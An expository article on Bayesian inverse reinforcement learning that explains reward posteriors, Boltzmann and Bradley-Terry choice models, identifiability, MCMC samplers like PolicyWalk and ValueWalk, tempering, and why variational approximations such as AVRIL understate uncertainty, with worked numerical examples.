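# Approximate and tempered Bayesian inference over reward functions

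## What does a probability distribution over reward functions say?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for what someone wants more. Engineers use such rules to train artificial agents. The rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or choosing a pleasant route. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain what a person does. The largest published application, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

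Work on that scale generally produces a single best guess of the reward function. The alternative is to keep a probability distribution over reward functions, which gives every candidate a weight. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) connects this approach with Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. The spread of the distribution then measures how uncertain the system still is about the person's preferences, and a designer can have the system act carefully, or ask, wherever the spread is large. If the spread is smaller than the evidence justifies, the system won't take these precautions where it should.

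### From rewards to choices, and back

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following an optimal policy from then on. Inference about people uses Q-values because people take most actions for the sake of something later, as someone hurrying towards a bus stop is probably trying to catch a bus.

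In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the inference into the form that most later work uses. Call the observed behaviour D, a list of states and the actions the person took in them. Start with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function R before any observation. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

The left-hand side is the reward posterior. The prior can be flat within bounds, or it can favour rewards near zero if most states probably don't matter. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of this behaviour if R were the person's reward function, and it has to come from a human model, an assumed rule linking rewards to choices. Ramachandran and Amir chose a Boltzmann rule:

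P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in state s. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two actions whose Q-values differ by 1. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin, at β = 1 they pick the better action 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps, because the model treats the choices as independent once the reward is fixed.

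The notation for this coefficient varies enough to cause confusion. Ramachandran and Amir write it as α, and Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) write it as c in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) instead divides by a number λ, so a small λ means a reliable person.

People can also state a preference between two things without doing either. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons alike, as choices from a set of options in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann rule shrinks to

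P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

At β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the Bradley–Terry model deliberately minimal and notes that it does not imply that human values really are scalar or logistic.

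Economists reached the same formula in a different way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives it from a person who always picks the option they value most, but whose valuation of each option includes a random shock that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices are exactly Boltzmann. In this interpretation, β measures how small the shocks are compared with the rewards, so a low β doesn't necessarily mean the person is careless.

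### Eighty choices out of a hundred

In this invented example, A won 80 of 100 recorded comparisons with B. We want to infer the reward gap d = r(A) − r(B) under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and a flat prior on d.

The likelihood peaks where the predicted share of wins equals the observed share, so 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.8, and the estimated gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. The spread depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood at that peak, which for this model is the number of comparisons times p(1 − p), here 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16. The variance is one over the curvature, so the standard deviation is 1/√16 = 0.25. With many items, the same method requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) sets out for a model of crowd-sourced judgements.

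A 90% credible interval is a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability. Here it extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from 0.98 to 1.80, which corresponds to the person choosing A between 73% and 86% of the time.

The 0.25 doesn't affect a plain choice between A and B. Ramachandran and Amir proved more generally that when an agent must settle on a policy and minimize only its expected loss, it does best by acting optimally for the mean of the posterior. The spread matters when the agent gives extra weight to bad cases or can still gather information before it acts.

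A 90% credible interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, according to the model. Its coverage is the share of cases in which such intervals actually contain the true value. Intervals are overconfident if their coverage is lower than the stated probability. The two figures agree, on average, if the true reward is drawn from the prior, the choices follow the human model, and the computation is exact. Simulations in which the model is true by construction support this. In *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), nominal 95% intervals for the effects of covariates (measured features of each pairing) contained the true value in 93.7% to 94.8% of runs with 100 or 200 subjects, and correcting for bias brought coverage even closer to 95%. Coverage can't be checked this way for real people, because nobody can observe their true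 reward.

### Uncertainty that data remove, and uncertainty they don't

Part of the spread in the example comes from a shortage of data. This part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons with the same 80% share would give a standard deviation of 0.025.

Another part of the uncertainty would remain however much behaviour was observed. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to put a vase in the middle of a table. The vase may belong in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. More demonstrations, with the cup moved around, would show which. More demonstrations would not resolve Ramachandran and Amir's example, a small world with four states. The expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in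 any one of the three would reasonably explain the behaviour.

How far behaviour can narrow down the reward function depends on the model of the human. If the expert is perfectly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses. The Boltzmann rule avoids this problem because it predicts uniformly random actions under a zero reward, so any steady preference is evidence against that reward. Much ambiguity remains, though. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave Boltzmann behaviour the same. One is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average. The other is potential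 shaping, which assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along any route, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. All the Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and the Boltzmann rule depends only on their differences.

Counting equations and unknowns gives the same result. Rawat and Rust note that knowing a policy perfectly over |S| states and |A| actions gives |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. A reward function that assigns a value to every state and action has |S||A| unknowns. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 48 equations for 64 unknowns, which is one equation too few for each state.

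Reward functions that predict identical behaviour have equal likelihoods, so the posterior divides probability among them in the same proportions as the prior, however many observations there are. The spread across them therefore comes entirely from the prior. If a method produces near-certainty about which of them is correct, that certainty came from the prior or from a mistake.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. In an environment where actions have different consequences, rewards that were equivalent in the original can lead to different optimal policies. If the change affects enough states, the data can leave the reward essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Observing the same person in two sufficiently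 different environments greatly reduces the ambiguity, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that it can determine the reward up to a constant.

Comparisons also don't fully determine the reward function. The 80 choices in the example fit r(A) = 1.386 and r(B) = 0 exactly as well as 101.386 and 100. They also fix only the product of β and the difference between the rewards, so if β were 0.5 the difference would be 2.77. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a version of both points for a related model, in which preferences leave an additive constant undetermined when the noise level is fixed, and the scale as well when the noise must be learned. The constant is often harmless, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that it may change what is optimal in tasks that can end early, since a small bonus on every step can make it worth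 prolonging the task.

The size of a reward gap can be measured only because people's answers are noisy. If A had won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, and a flat prior would yield no proper posterior. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited Boltzmann-noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than error-free ones, which give only an ordering. They add that this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

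### Two ways for the spread to be wrong

The exact posterior is what Bayes' rule gives for the stated prior and human model, without approximation. It can rarely be computed, because each candidate reward requires solving a separate planning problem to get its Q-values, and the sum over all candidates has no closed form. Practitioners instead draw samples from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. The 0.25 above is also an approximation, calculated by treating the posterior as a symmetrical bell curve. The exact posterior in the example is slightly lopsided, with a mean of 1.405 and a standard deviation of 0.253, but the difference is too small to matter.

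Suppose the human model is correct, so the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and all 100 answers are independent, but a poor algorithm returns a standard deviation of 0.125, half what it should be. Under a normal approximation, the algorithm's 90% intervals contain the true gap only 59% of the time.

Suppose instead that the algorithm is perfect, but the 100 records are 25 judgements that a clerk entered four times each. The likelihood treats the records as separate choices, so it counts each judgement four times. The 25 judgements support a standard deviation of 1/√(25 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5, but the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.25. Coverage is again 59%, and improving the algorithm will not raise it.

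| Computation | The 100 records | Stated standard deviation | Supported by the evidence | Coverage of "90%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Spread halved | Independent | 0.125 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Exact | 25 judgements, each entered four times | 0.25 | 0.5 | 59% |
| Spread halved | 25 judgements, each entered four times | 0.125 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Spread doubled | 25 judgements, each entered four times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |

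In the last row, a bad algorithm happens to undo the damage done by a bad likelihood. Tempering aims for the same effect by deliberately weakening the likelihood.

A wrong human model can also concentrate the distribution around the wrong rewards. If the person's true β is 0.5, the true gap is 2.77, more than five standard deviations from the estimate of 1.386, and more data only tightens the posterior around that estimate. The model fits the data perfectly throughout, so comparing predicted with observed choices between A and B would not reveal the error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, through experiments and theory, that overestimating a person's reliability in this way is particularly harmful.

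Both errors turn up in practice. Bajgar and colleagues criticise an earlier variational method, by Chan and van der Schaar, for tying the reward to one estimate of the Q-values, which leaves its variance far below that of the true Bayesian posterior, whoever the demonstrator is. On the modelling side, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked language models using other language models as judges, and found that the coverage of its 95% intervals improved greatly once the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the judges' quality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect anyone to remove this kind of error completely, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

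Errors in the computation and errors in the human model need different remedies and different tests. Researchers can check an approximation against a slow but trustworthy sampler, as Bajgar and colleagues do for their own method in small gridworlds. Close agreement there is good evidence that the computation is accurate, but it doesn't test the human model, because both methods assume the same likelihood.

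## How can sampling give the wrong spread?

The trusted sampler in such a check is reliable only in the long run. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods move through the space of reward functions one step at a time, under a rule that makes the share of time spent in any region approach that region's posterior probability as the number of steps grows without limit. The recorded steps are then treated as samples from the posterior, and their standard deviation as its spread. If someone stops the run after 200 steps, the estimated spread can be badly wrong, and on average it is too narrow.

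### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the first sampler for reward posteriors, PolicyWalk. It represents a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each state, and allows only values on a grid with spacing δ. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random reward function R on the grid and solve the planning problem for it, which gives an optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point, R′, chosen at random.
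3. Calculate the Q-values under R′ for someone who keeps to the old policy. This is cheap, because the Q-values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards.
4. If some action now beats the one the old policy takes, solve the planning problem again, starting from the old policy. A few rounds of improvement are usually enough.
5. Divide the posterior probability of R′ by that of R. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to R′. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at R.
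6. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the term P(D) in Bayes' rule cancels and there is no need to sum over all reward functions. In the earlier example, where A won 80 of 100 comparisons, suppose the walk is at the peak, a reward gap of 1.386. It would accept a proposal to raise the gap by 0.25, one standard deviation, 62% of the time, and a proposal to raise it by 0.75 only 2% of the time. These moves to less probable rewards produce the spread, because a walk that only went uphill would stop at the peak.

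A random walk explores slowly if its steps are too large or too small. Large steps mostly land on improbable rewards, so the sampler rejects them and records the same point again. Small steps make each sample nearly identical to the last. A random walk needs about k² steps to get k steps from its start, so with a grid spacing of 0.01, it would need around 625 steps to cover one standard deviation of 0.25. It would need several times that if the steps were shared among many states.

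Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires a flat prior and rewards no larger than about one over the number of states. They argue that the limit on rewards is harmless because multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. This argument works for finding a good policy but not for getting the spread right. The Boltzmann rule depends on β times the reward, so shrinking the rewards at a fixed β amounts to assuming a less reliable person, which gives a different posterior. Raising β to compensate brings back an exponential factor that the limit on rewards was meant to remove.

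Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the guarantee soon becomes vacuous as the number of states grows, so users still face the usual difficulty of judging when a chain has run long enough. They consider the planning problem inside the sampling loop a bigger obstacle. When planning requires training a deep network, one solution can take hours, and the sampler needs thousands.

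### ValueWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes one line. The Q-value already includes the future, so subtracting the discounted value of the best continuation leaves the immediate reward:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

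where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. This is the Bellman equation, rearranged. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the action leads with equal probability to two states whose best actions are worth 4 and 2. The continuation is worth 3 on average, so the immediate reward is 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3.

Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values, derives the rewards from them, and evaluates the prior on the rewards and the likelihood on the Q-values. A correction factor accounts for how the conversion stretches some regions of the space and squeezes others, though they found that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples. They also prove that the walk through reward functions satisfies detailed balance. Once the walk has settled, it moves from any reward function to any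 other exactly as often as it moves back, which keeps the samples distributed according to the posterior.

The simpler arithmetic also makes it easy to calculate the gradient, the direction in which the posterior probability rises fastest. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient to make longer jumps. It treats the current point as a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions, gives the ball a random push, and lets it roll for a while. The ball tends to end up far from where it started but still in a probable region, so the sampler rejects few proposals and successive samples are less alike. ValueWalk uses a version called the no-U-turn sampler, which ends each roll when the ball starts to head back.

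A comparison of ValueWalk and PolicyWalk used a 3 × 3 grid with 50 recorded steps of behaviour. It drew 1,000 samples with ValueWalk and a million with PolicyWalk, whose samples are much more correlated. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, showed no significant difference for any of the nine rewards (all p-values were above 0.2). Since the two programs generate samples differently, this is good evidence that neither contains a serious mistake, but it is weaker evidence that the tails are correct. With 1,000 independent samples from one sampler, a gap has to exceed about 4 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and 4 points is a large error in the worst 10% of a distribution. The test also checks each reward separately, so it can't detect errors in how the rewards vary together.

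The speed comparison used grids of three sizes. An effective sample is the amount of correlated output equivalent to one independent draw. The middle row shows PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo added, to distinguish how much of the gain comes from better jumps and how much from working with Q-values.

| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
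| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better jumps account for a factor of 13 and the reversed calculation for a factor of 24. PolicyWalk would need nearly three days to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk would need 13 minutes. So the choice of algorithm largely determines whether anyone will run the chain for long enough.

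ValueWalk's calculation is exact only when there are finitely many states and actions. For continuous states, it uses a neural network for the Q-values and estimates the continuation value from sampled next states, and those runs took between 2 and 19 hours. ValueWalk also works best when every state has its own reward. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) found it unsuitable for a 36-state grid in which only three unknown numbers, for water, mud and lava, determined the rewards, so they went back to PolicyWalk. A likely reason is that almost any set of Q-values ValueWalk could propose implies rewards that three such numbers can't produce.

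### Stopping a correct chain too early

The autocorrelation time, τ, measures how slowly a chain forgets where it was. A chain of n samples estimates the mean about as precisely as n/τ independent draws would, and n/τ is its effective sample size. Correlation also affects the spread. A short chain covers only part of the posterior, and its average lies in the middle of that part. Deviations from the chain's own average therefore understate deviations from the true mean. The expected shortfall equals the variance of the chain's average, which is about σ²τ/n, where σ² is the true posterior variance. So

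expected sample variance ≈ σ²(1 − τ/n).

If 200 samples have an autocorrelation time of 50 (figures invented for illustration), the effective sample size is 4. The variance is then about 25% too small, and the standard deviation 13% too small. With 1,000 samples the variance would be 5% too small, and with 5,000 it would be 1%. The formula is an approximation. For the simplest kind of correlated chain, in which each sample keeps a fixed fraction of the previous one's deviation, the exact shortfall in variance with 200 samples is 22%.

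The intervals are worse than this suggests, because the chain's average is also off-centre, typically by half a posterior standard deviation. Together the two errors reduce the coverage of a nominal 90% interval to about 80%, even if the prior and the human model are exactly right. These figures are averages over many runs. An individual chain can also give too wide a spread, for instance if it started somewhere improbable and its early samples include points from before it reached the more probable region. Practitioners discard these early samples as a warm-up period.

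Researchers do use chains of this length. In active learning, the system repeatedly chooses what the person should demonstrate next and needs a fresh posterior after every answer. For their grid experiments, Bajgar and colleagues discarded 100 warm-up steps, collected 200 samples, and generally kept 50. In a later paper on the same problem, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) collected 200, 500 or 1,000 samples depending on the environment and kept every other one. The longest of these chains took about five minutes, which adds up to more than 12 hours for a single run of 150 rounds of questions. The spread in these experiments may still have been accurate, because the no-U-turn sampler can bring τ down close to 1, where the shortfall with 200 samples is only half a percent. But a chain's accuracy can't be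 judged from its length without also knowing τ.

Thinning, for example by keeping only every fourth sample, doesn't correct the variance. It divides both n and τ by about four, so τ/n stays about the same. It does leave fewer reward functions to evaluate later.

The tails are harder to estimate than the variance. A cautious agent might judge its plans by their average outcome in the worst 10% of cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). With 50 retained samples, that average is computed from only five. Suppose the outcome has a normal distribution and the samples are independent. The true worst-10% average is 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. The five-sample estimate is on average 1.71 below, which is slightly too optimistic, and it varies from run to run by about 0.27 standard deviations. Correlation between samples makes the estimate much worse. A chain equivalent to four independent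 draws has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of containing nothing from the worst tenth of outcomes, in which case the estimate is computed entirely from less extreme ones.

A chain can also miss a whole region of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir describe reward posteriors as typically multimodal, with several separate peaks. In the 3 × 3 grid from the ValueWalk tests, the person always heads for the top right corner, where the episode ends. The corner may be rewarding, or the other squares may be unpleasant and the person may want to leave. ValueWalk's samples included both possibilities, and the corner's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too. A chain has to change several rewards together to get from one explanation to the other.

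A chain may never cross from one peak of the posterior to another if the rewards between them are improbable. Suppose a posterior has two equal peaks, at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall standard deviation is 2.06, but a chain that stays at one peak gives an estimate of about 0.5. Running it ten times as long may only make that wrong estimate more precise.

### What the usual checks can miss

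The standard precaution is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The most common measure is R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992. For long chains it is roughly

R-hat ≈ √((W + B) / W),

where W is the average variance within the chains and B is the variance of their means. If all the chains have found the same distribution, B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. In the 3 × 3 grid, ValueWalk's R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward.

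If two of four chains settle at each peak of the two-peaked posterior, W is 0.25, B is 5.33, and R-hat is 4.7, a clear warning. But if each chain is equally likely to settle at either peak, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four settle at the same one. R-hat is then 1.00, and the reported spread is a quarter of the true spread. Scattering the starting points widely makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody knows in advance where the peaks are.

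The original R-hat has a second weakness, which matters particularly for the spread. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) shows that it fails when the chains have heavy tails or different variances. Two chains could have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.25 and 1. Their estimates of how uncertain the system should be would differ by a factor of four, yet R-hat would be about 1 because it compares only the means. The paper's replacement uses the ranks of the samples instead of their values. It also compares how far each chain's samples lie from the overall median, which reveals differences in spread.

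Effective sample size has a similar limitation, because it depends on the quantity being estimated. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often jumps from one side of the posterior to the other, so errors in the mean cancel quickly, while the distance from the centre may change slowly. The effective sample size can then be high for the mean and low for the standard deviation. Vehtari and colleagues recommend separate measures for individual quantiles, which would show how much information supports the estimate of, say, the lower end of a 90% interval. A single figure such as ValueWalk's 0.77 seconds per effective sample may not apply to the tails. Since the program estimates τ from the chain, a chain stuck at one peak can also have a high effective sample size.

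Simulations can test a sampler's spread against a known true reward, without relying on the chain itself. In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues created 100 random 8 × 8 grids, simulated a Boltzmann-rational person in each with a known β, and drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid. The 90% intervals contained the true reward 88.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 points. If the whole shortfall came from intervals that were too narrow, the standard deviations would be only about 3% too small. Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to sampling, because the researchers made the highest-reward squares terminal and the prior didn't account for this. Even the exact posterior might therefore not have reached 90%. Long ValueWalk chains still seem accurate enough on problems of this size to serve as a reference for faster methods, but the result doesn't carry over to chains of 200 samples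 or to larger problems.

### Temperature as a search aid

One remedy for a stuck chain is to raise the sampler's temperature, T, temporarily. The sampler raises the probability ratio in the acceptance step to the power 1/T, so a higher temperature makes it more likely to accept less probable reward functions. Suppose a proposal is e¹⁰⁰ times less probable than the current reward function. At T = 1, the chain will almost never accept it. At T = 100, the exponent shrinks from −100 to −1, and the chain accepts it about 37% of the time, so it can cross low-probability regions that would otherwise confine it.

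Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use this idea for rewards that depend on history. In one of their tasks, reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has picked up coffee first. They represent such rewards as machines with a few memory states, and even small problems allow millions of these machines. A high β makes similar machines differ enormously in likelihood, so the search gets stuck. They therefore use simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, from 100,000 to 300 in the coffee task. They run the search three times and keep the highest-scoring machine. This gives a single best guess with no spread, which suits them because they see no clear meaning in an average of several machines.

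Temperature can also help a sampler meant to produce a spread. In parallel tempering, which Topper and colleagues mention as a possible extension, several chains run at different temperatures and occasionally swap positions. The hot chains find new peaks, and the swaps bring these to the chain at T = 1. Only samples from that chain are kept, so the target is still the exact posterior, and temperature affects only how quickly the chain converges to it.

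A tempered posterior also raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, but it keeps that power throughout, so the wider distribution is itself the target. In the example with 80 wins out of 100, η = 1/4 gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 0.25, however long the chain runs. That is correct if the records are 25 judgements entered four times each, but twice as large as it should be if they are 100 independent judgements.

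The two uses can look identical in code. Ordinary annealing flattens the prior along with the likelihood, but Topper and colleagues apply the temperature T to the likelihood alone, so the prior keeps its influence. While T is constant, their acceptance rule matches that of a sampler for the tempered posterior with η = 1/T. In the coffee task, T reaches its minimum of 300 after roughly 700 of the 1,000 steps and stays there, so η = 1/300. Using the standard deviation of those last steps as the spread of the exact posterior would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

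## Why do variational approximations often come out too narrow?

ValueWalk takes hours on simple control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's variational method, takes one to five minutes on the same tasks, according to Bajgar and colleagues. It is faster because it uses optimisation instead of sampling. Variational inference starts with a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the exact posterior.

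A variational method can get only as close to the posterior as its family of distributions allows, however long it runs. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) add in *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* that the approximation generally has too little variance because of how the method measures closeness.

### The measure of closeness

Write p for the exact posterior and q for the approximation. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

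KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(R) − ln p(R)],

which is the average log ratio of q to p over reward functions drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Nobody can calculate this directly, because p contains the intractable term P(D). But substituting Bayes' rule for p gives

KL(q‖p) = ln P(D) − { E_q[ln P(D | R)] − KL(q‖prior) }.

The first term is the same for every q, so the q that maximises the part in braces, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), also minimises the divergence. The ELBO is higher when q puts more probability on reward functions under which the observed behaviour is likely, and lower when q is far from the prior.

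Because the average is over draws from q, putting probability where p has little increases the divergence much more than missing a region where p has a lot. If q puts 10% of its probability in a region where p has only 0.01%, that region adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001) = 0.69 to the divergence, and the total is 0.60 once the rest of the probability is included. If the figures are swapped, so that q has 0.01% in a region where p has 10%, the total is only 0.10. Minimising KL(q‖p) therefore produces approximations that avoid improbable regions, even if they miss some probable ones.

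The earlier posterior has two equal peaks at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bell curve with the correct overall mean and standard deviation, 0 and 2.06, has a divergence of 2.10, because much of its probability lies in the gap between the peaks. A bell curve that fits only one peak has a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69. The optimiser therefore settles on one peak and gives a standard deviation about a quarter of the true one. This narrow fit is the correct solution to the optimisation problem, whereas a sampler that gets stuck on one peak does so by bad luck.

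Minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p‖q), would give the wide bell curve, but that requires averages over p, which the method was meant to avoid.

The lopsided penalty doesn't make the approximation too narrow if the family contains the posterior. In the example with 80 wins out of 100, the posterior for the reward gap is nearly a bell curve, so a fitted bell curve would have about the right standard deviation, 0.25. With several rewards, the approximation can be too narrow even if the posterior has a single peak.

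### Two correlated rewards

A common shortcut is to give each reward its own bell curve and treat the rewards as independent. The number of parameters then grows in proportion to the number of rewards, whereas modeling the correlations would make it grow with the square of that number.

Suppose the exact posterior for r(A) and r(B) is a two-dimensional bell curve in which each reward has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If A turns out to be better than expected, B probably will too. For an independent approximation with variance v for each reward, the divergence works out as

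KL(q‖p) = v/0.19 − ln v − 1.83.

The first term grows as q puts more probability where the posterior has little, and the second falls as q gets wider. The minimum is at v = 0.19, which is 1 − 0.9², the variance r(A) would have if r(B) were known. The divergence there is 0.83, compared with 3.43 for an approximation with the correct variances of 1.

The posterior is a long, thin ridge along the line where the two rewards are equal, but the approximation has to be a circle. A circle as wide as the ridge is long would mostly lie off the ridge, so the best fit is a small circle inside it. In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) prove that for bell curves in any number of dimensions, the best independent approximation never overstates an individual variance, and it understates at least one if any of the variables are correlated.

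The result is different for combinations of the rewards:

| Quantity | Variance in the exact posterior | Variance in the approximation | Coverage of "90%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(A) or r(B) alone | 1 | 0.19 | 53% |
| r(A) + r(B) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 40% |
| r(A) − r(B) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 98% |

A choice between A and B depends on their difference. The approximation is too wide for the difference, so a system using it would be too hesitant. Whether to pay a known price for a trip that includes both A and B depends on their sum. The system would be too confident about this decision, because the approximation's standard deviation for the sum is less than a third of the correct value.

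Comparisons tend to produce this kind of posterior because they give information about the differences between rewards but not about their overall level. If two rewards have independent priors with a variance of 1.9 each, their sum and difference both have a variance of 3.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, about 19 comparisons between closely matched options reduce the variance of the difference to 0.2 but leave the variance of the sum at 3.8. These are the figures in the table, and they give a correlation of 0.9 between the two rewards.

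The shrinkage gets worse with more options. If people compare every pair in a set of equally good options equally often, all pairs of rewards have the same correlation. Margossian and Saul show that with a constant correlation of 0.9, the approximate variances fall towards a tenth of the true ones as the number of rewards grows. The entropy per reward, however, becomes nearly correct. By their formulas, it is too low by 0.42 with two rewards but by only 0.03 with a hundred. With a hundred rewards, someone who checked only the entropy would see almost no error, although each reward's interval would be less than a third of its proper width.

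Using a different measure of closeness changes which quantities the approximation gets wrong. In the two-reward example, minimising KL(p‖q) gives each reward its correct variance of 1, but the sum then has a variance of 2 instead of 3.8, and the difference has a variance of 2 instead of 0.2. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that, whatever the measure, an independent approximation to a correlated posterior can match at most one of three things: the individual variances, the precisions (which reflect how uncertain each reward would be if all the others were known), or the generalised variance (which measures the overall volume of the distribution).

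More data doesn't solve the problem either. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) proves that, under suitable conditions, the centre of an independent approximation converges to the right value, but its spread remains too small. *Beyond prediction* (2015) explains that posteriors generally approach a bell curve as data accumulate, so the two-reward calculation becomes more accurate for any parameters that stay correlated. The result is less predictable for posteriors with other shapes. In Margossian and Saul's experiments on these, the approximation overstated some individual variances but understated them on average.

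### AVRIL's single Q-function

AVRIL treats rewards as independent bell curves, and it also narrows those curves in a second way. Chan and van der Schaar designed it for settings such as intensive care, where a system has to learn from records and can't try out treatments. It trains two neural networks together. The first is the reward encoder, which takes a state and outputs a mean and variance for the reward there. The second outputs Q-values, which the Boltzmann rule turns into predicted actions.

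A full variational method would need separate Q-values for every reward function that the encoder considers plausible, which would bring back the planning problem. AVRIL uses one Q-function for the whole distribution. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this step "theoretically suspect", because any set of Q-values belongs to just one reward function. They keep the networks consistent through the Bellman equation. A demonstrated step from state s to state s′, followed by action a′, implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), and this implied reward should be plausible under the encoder's bell curve. For each step, training maximises

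ln P(action) − KL(bell curve‖prior) + λ ln q(implied reward),

where q is the density of the bell curve and the constraint weight λ sets how firmly the two networks are tied together.

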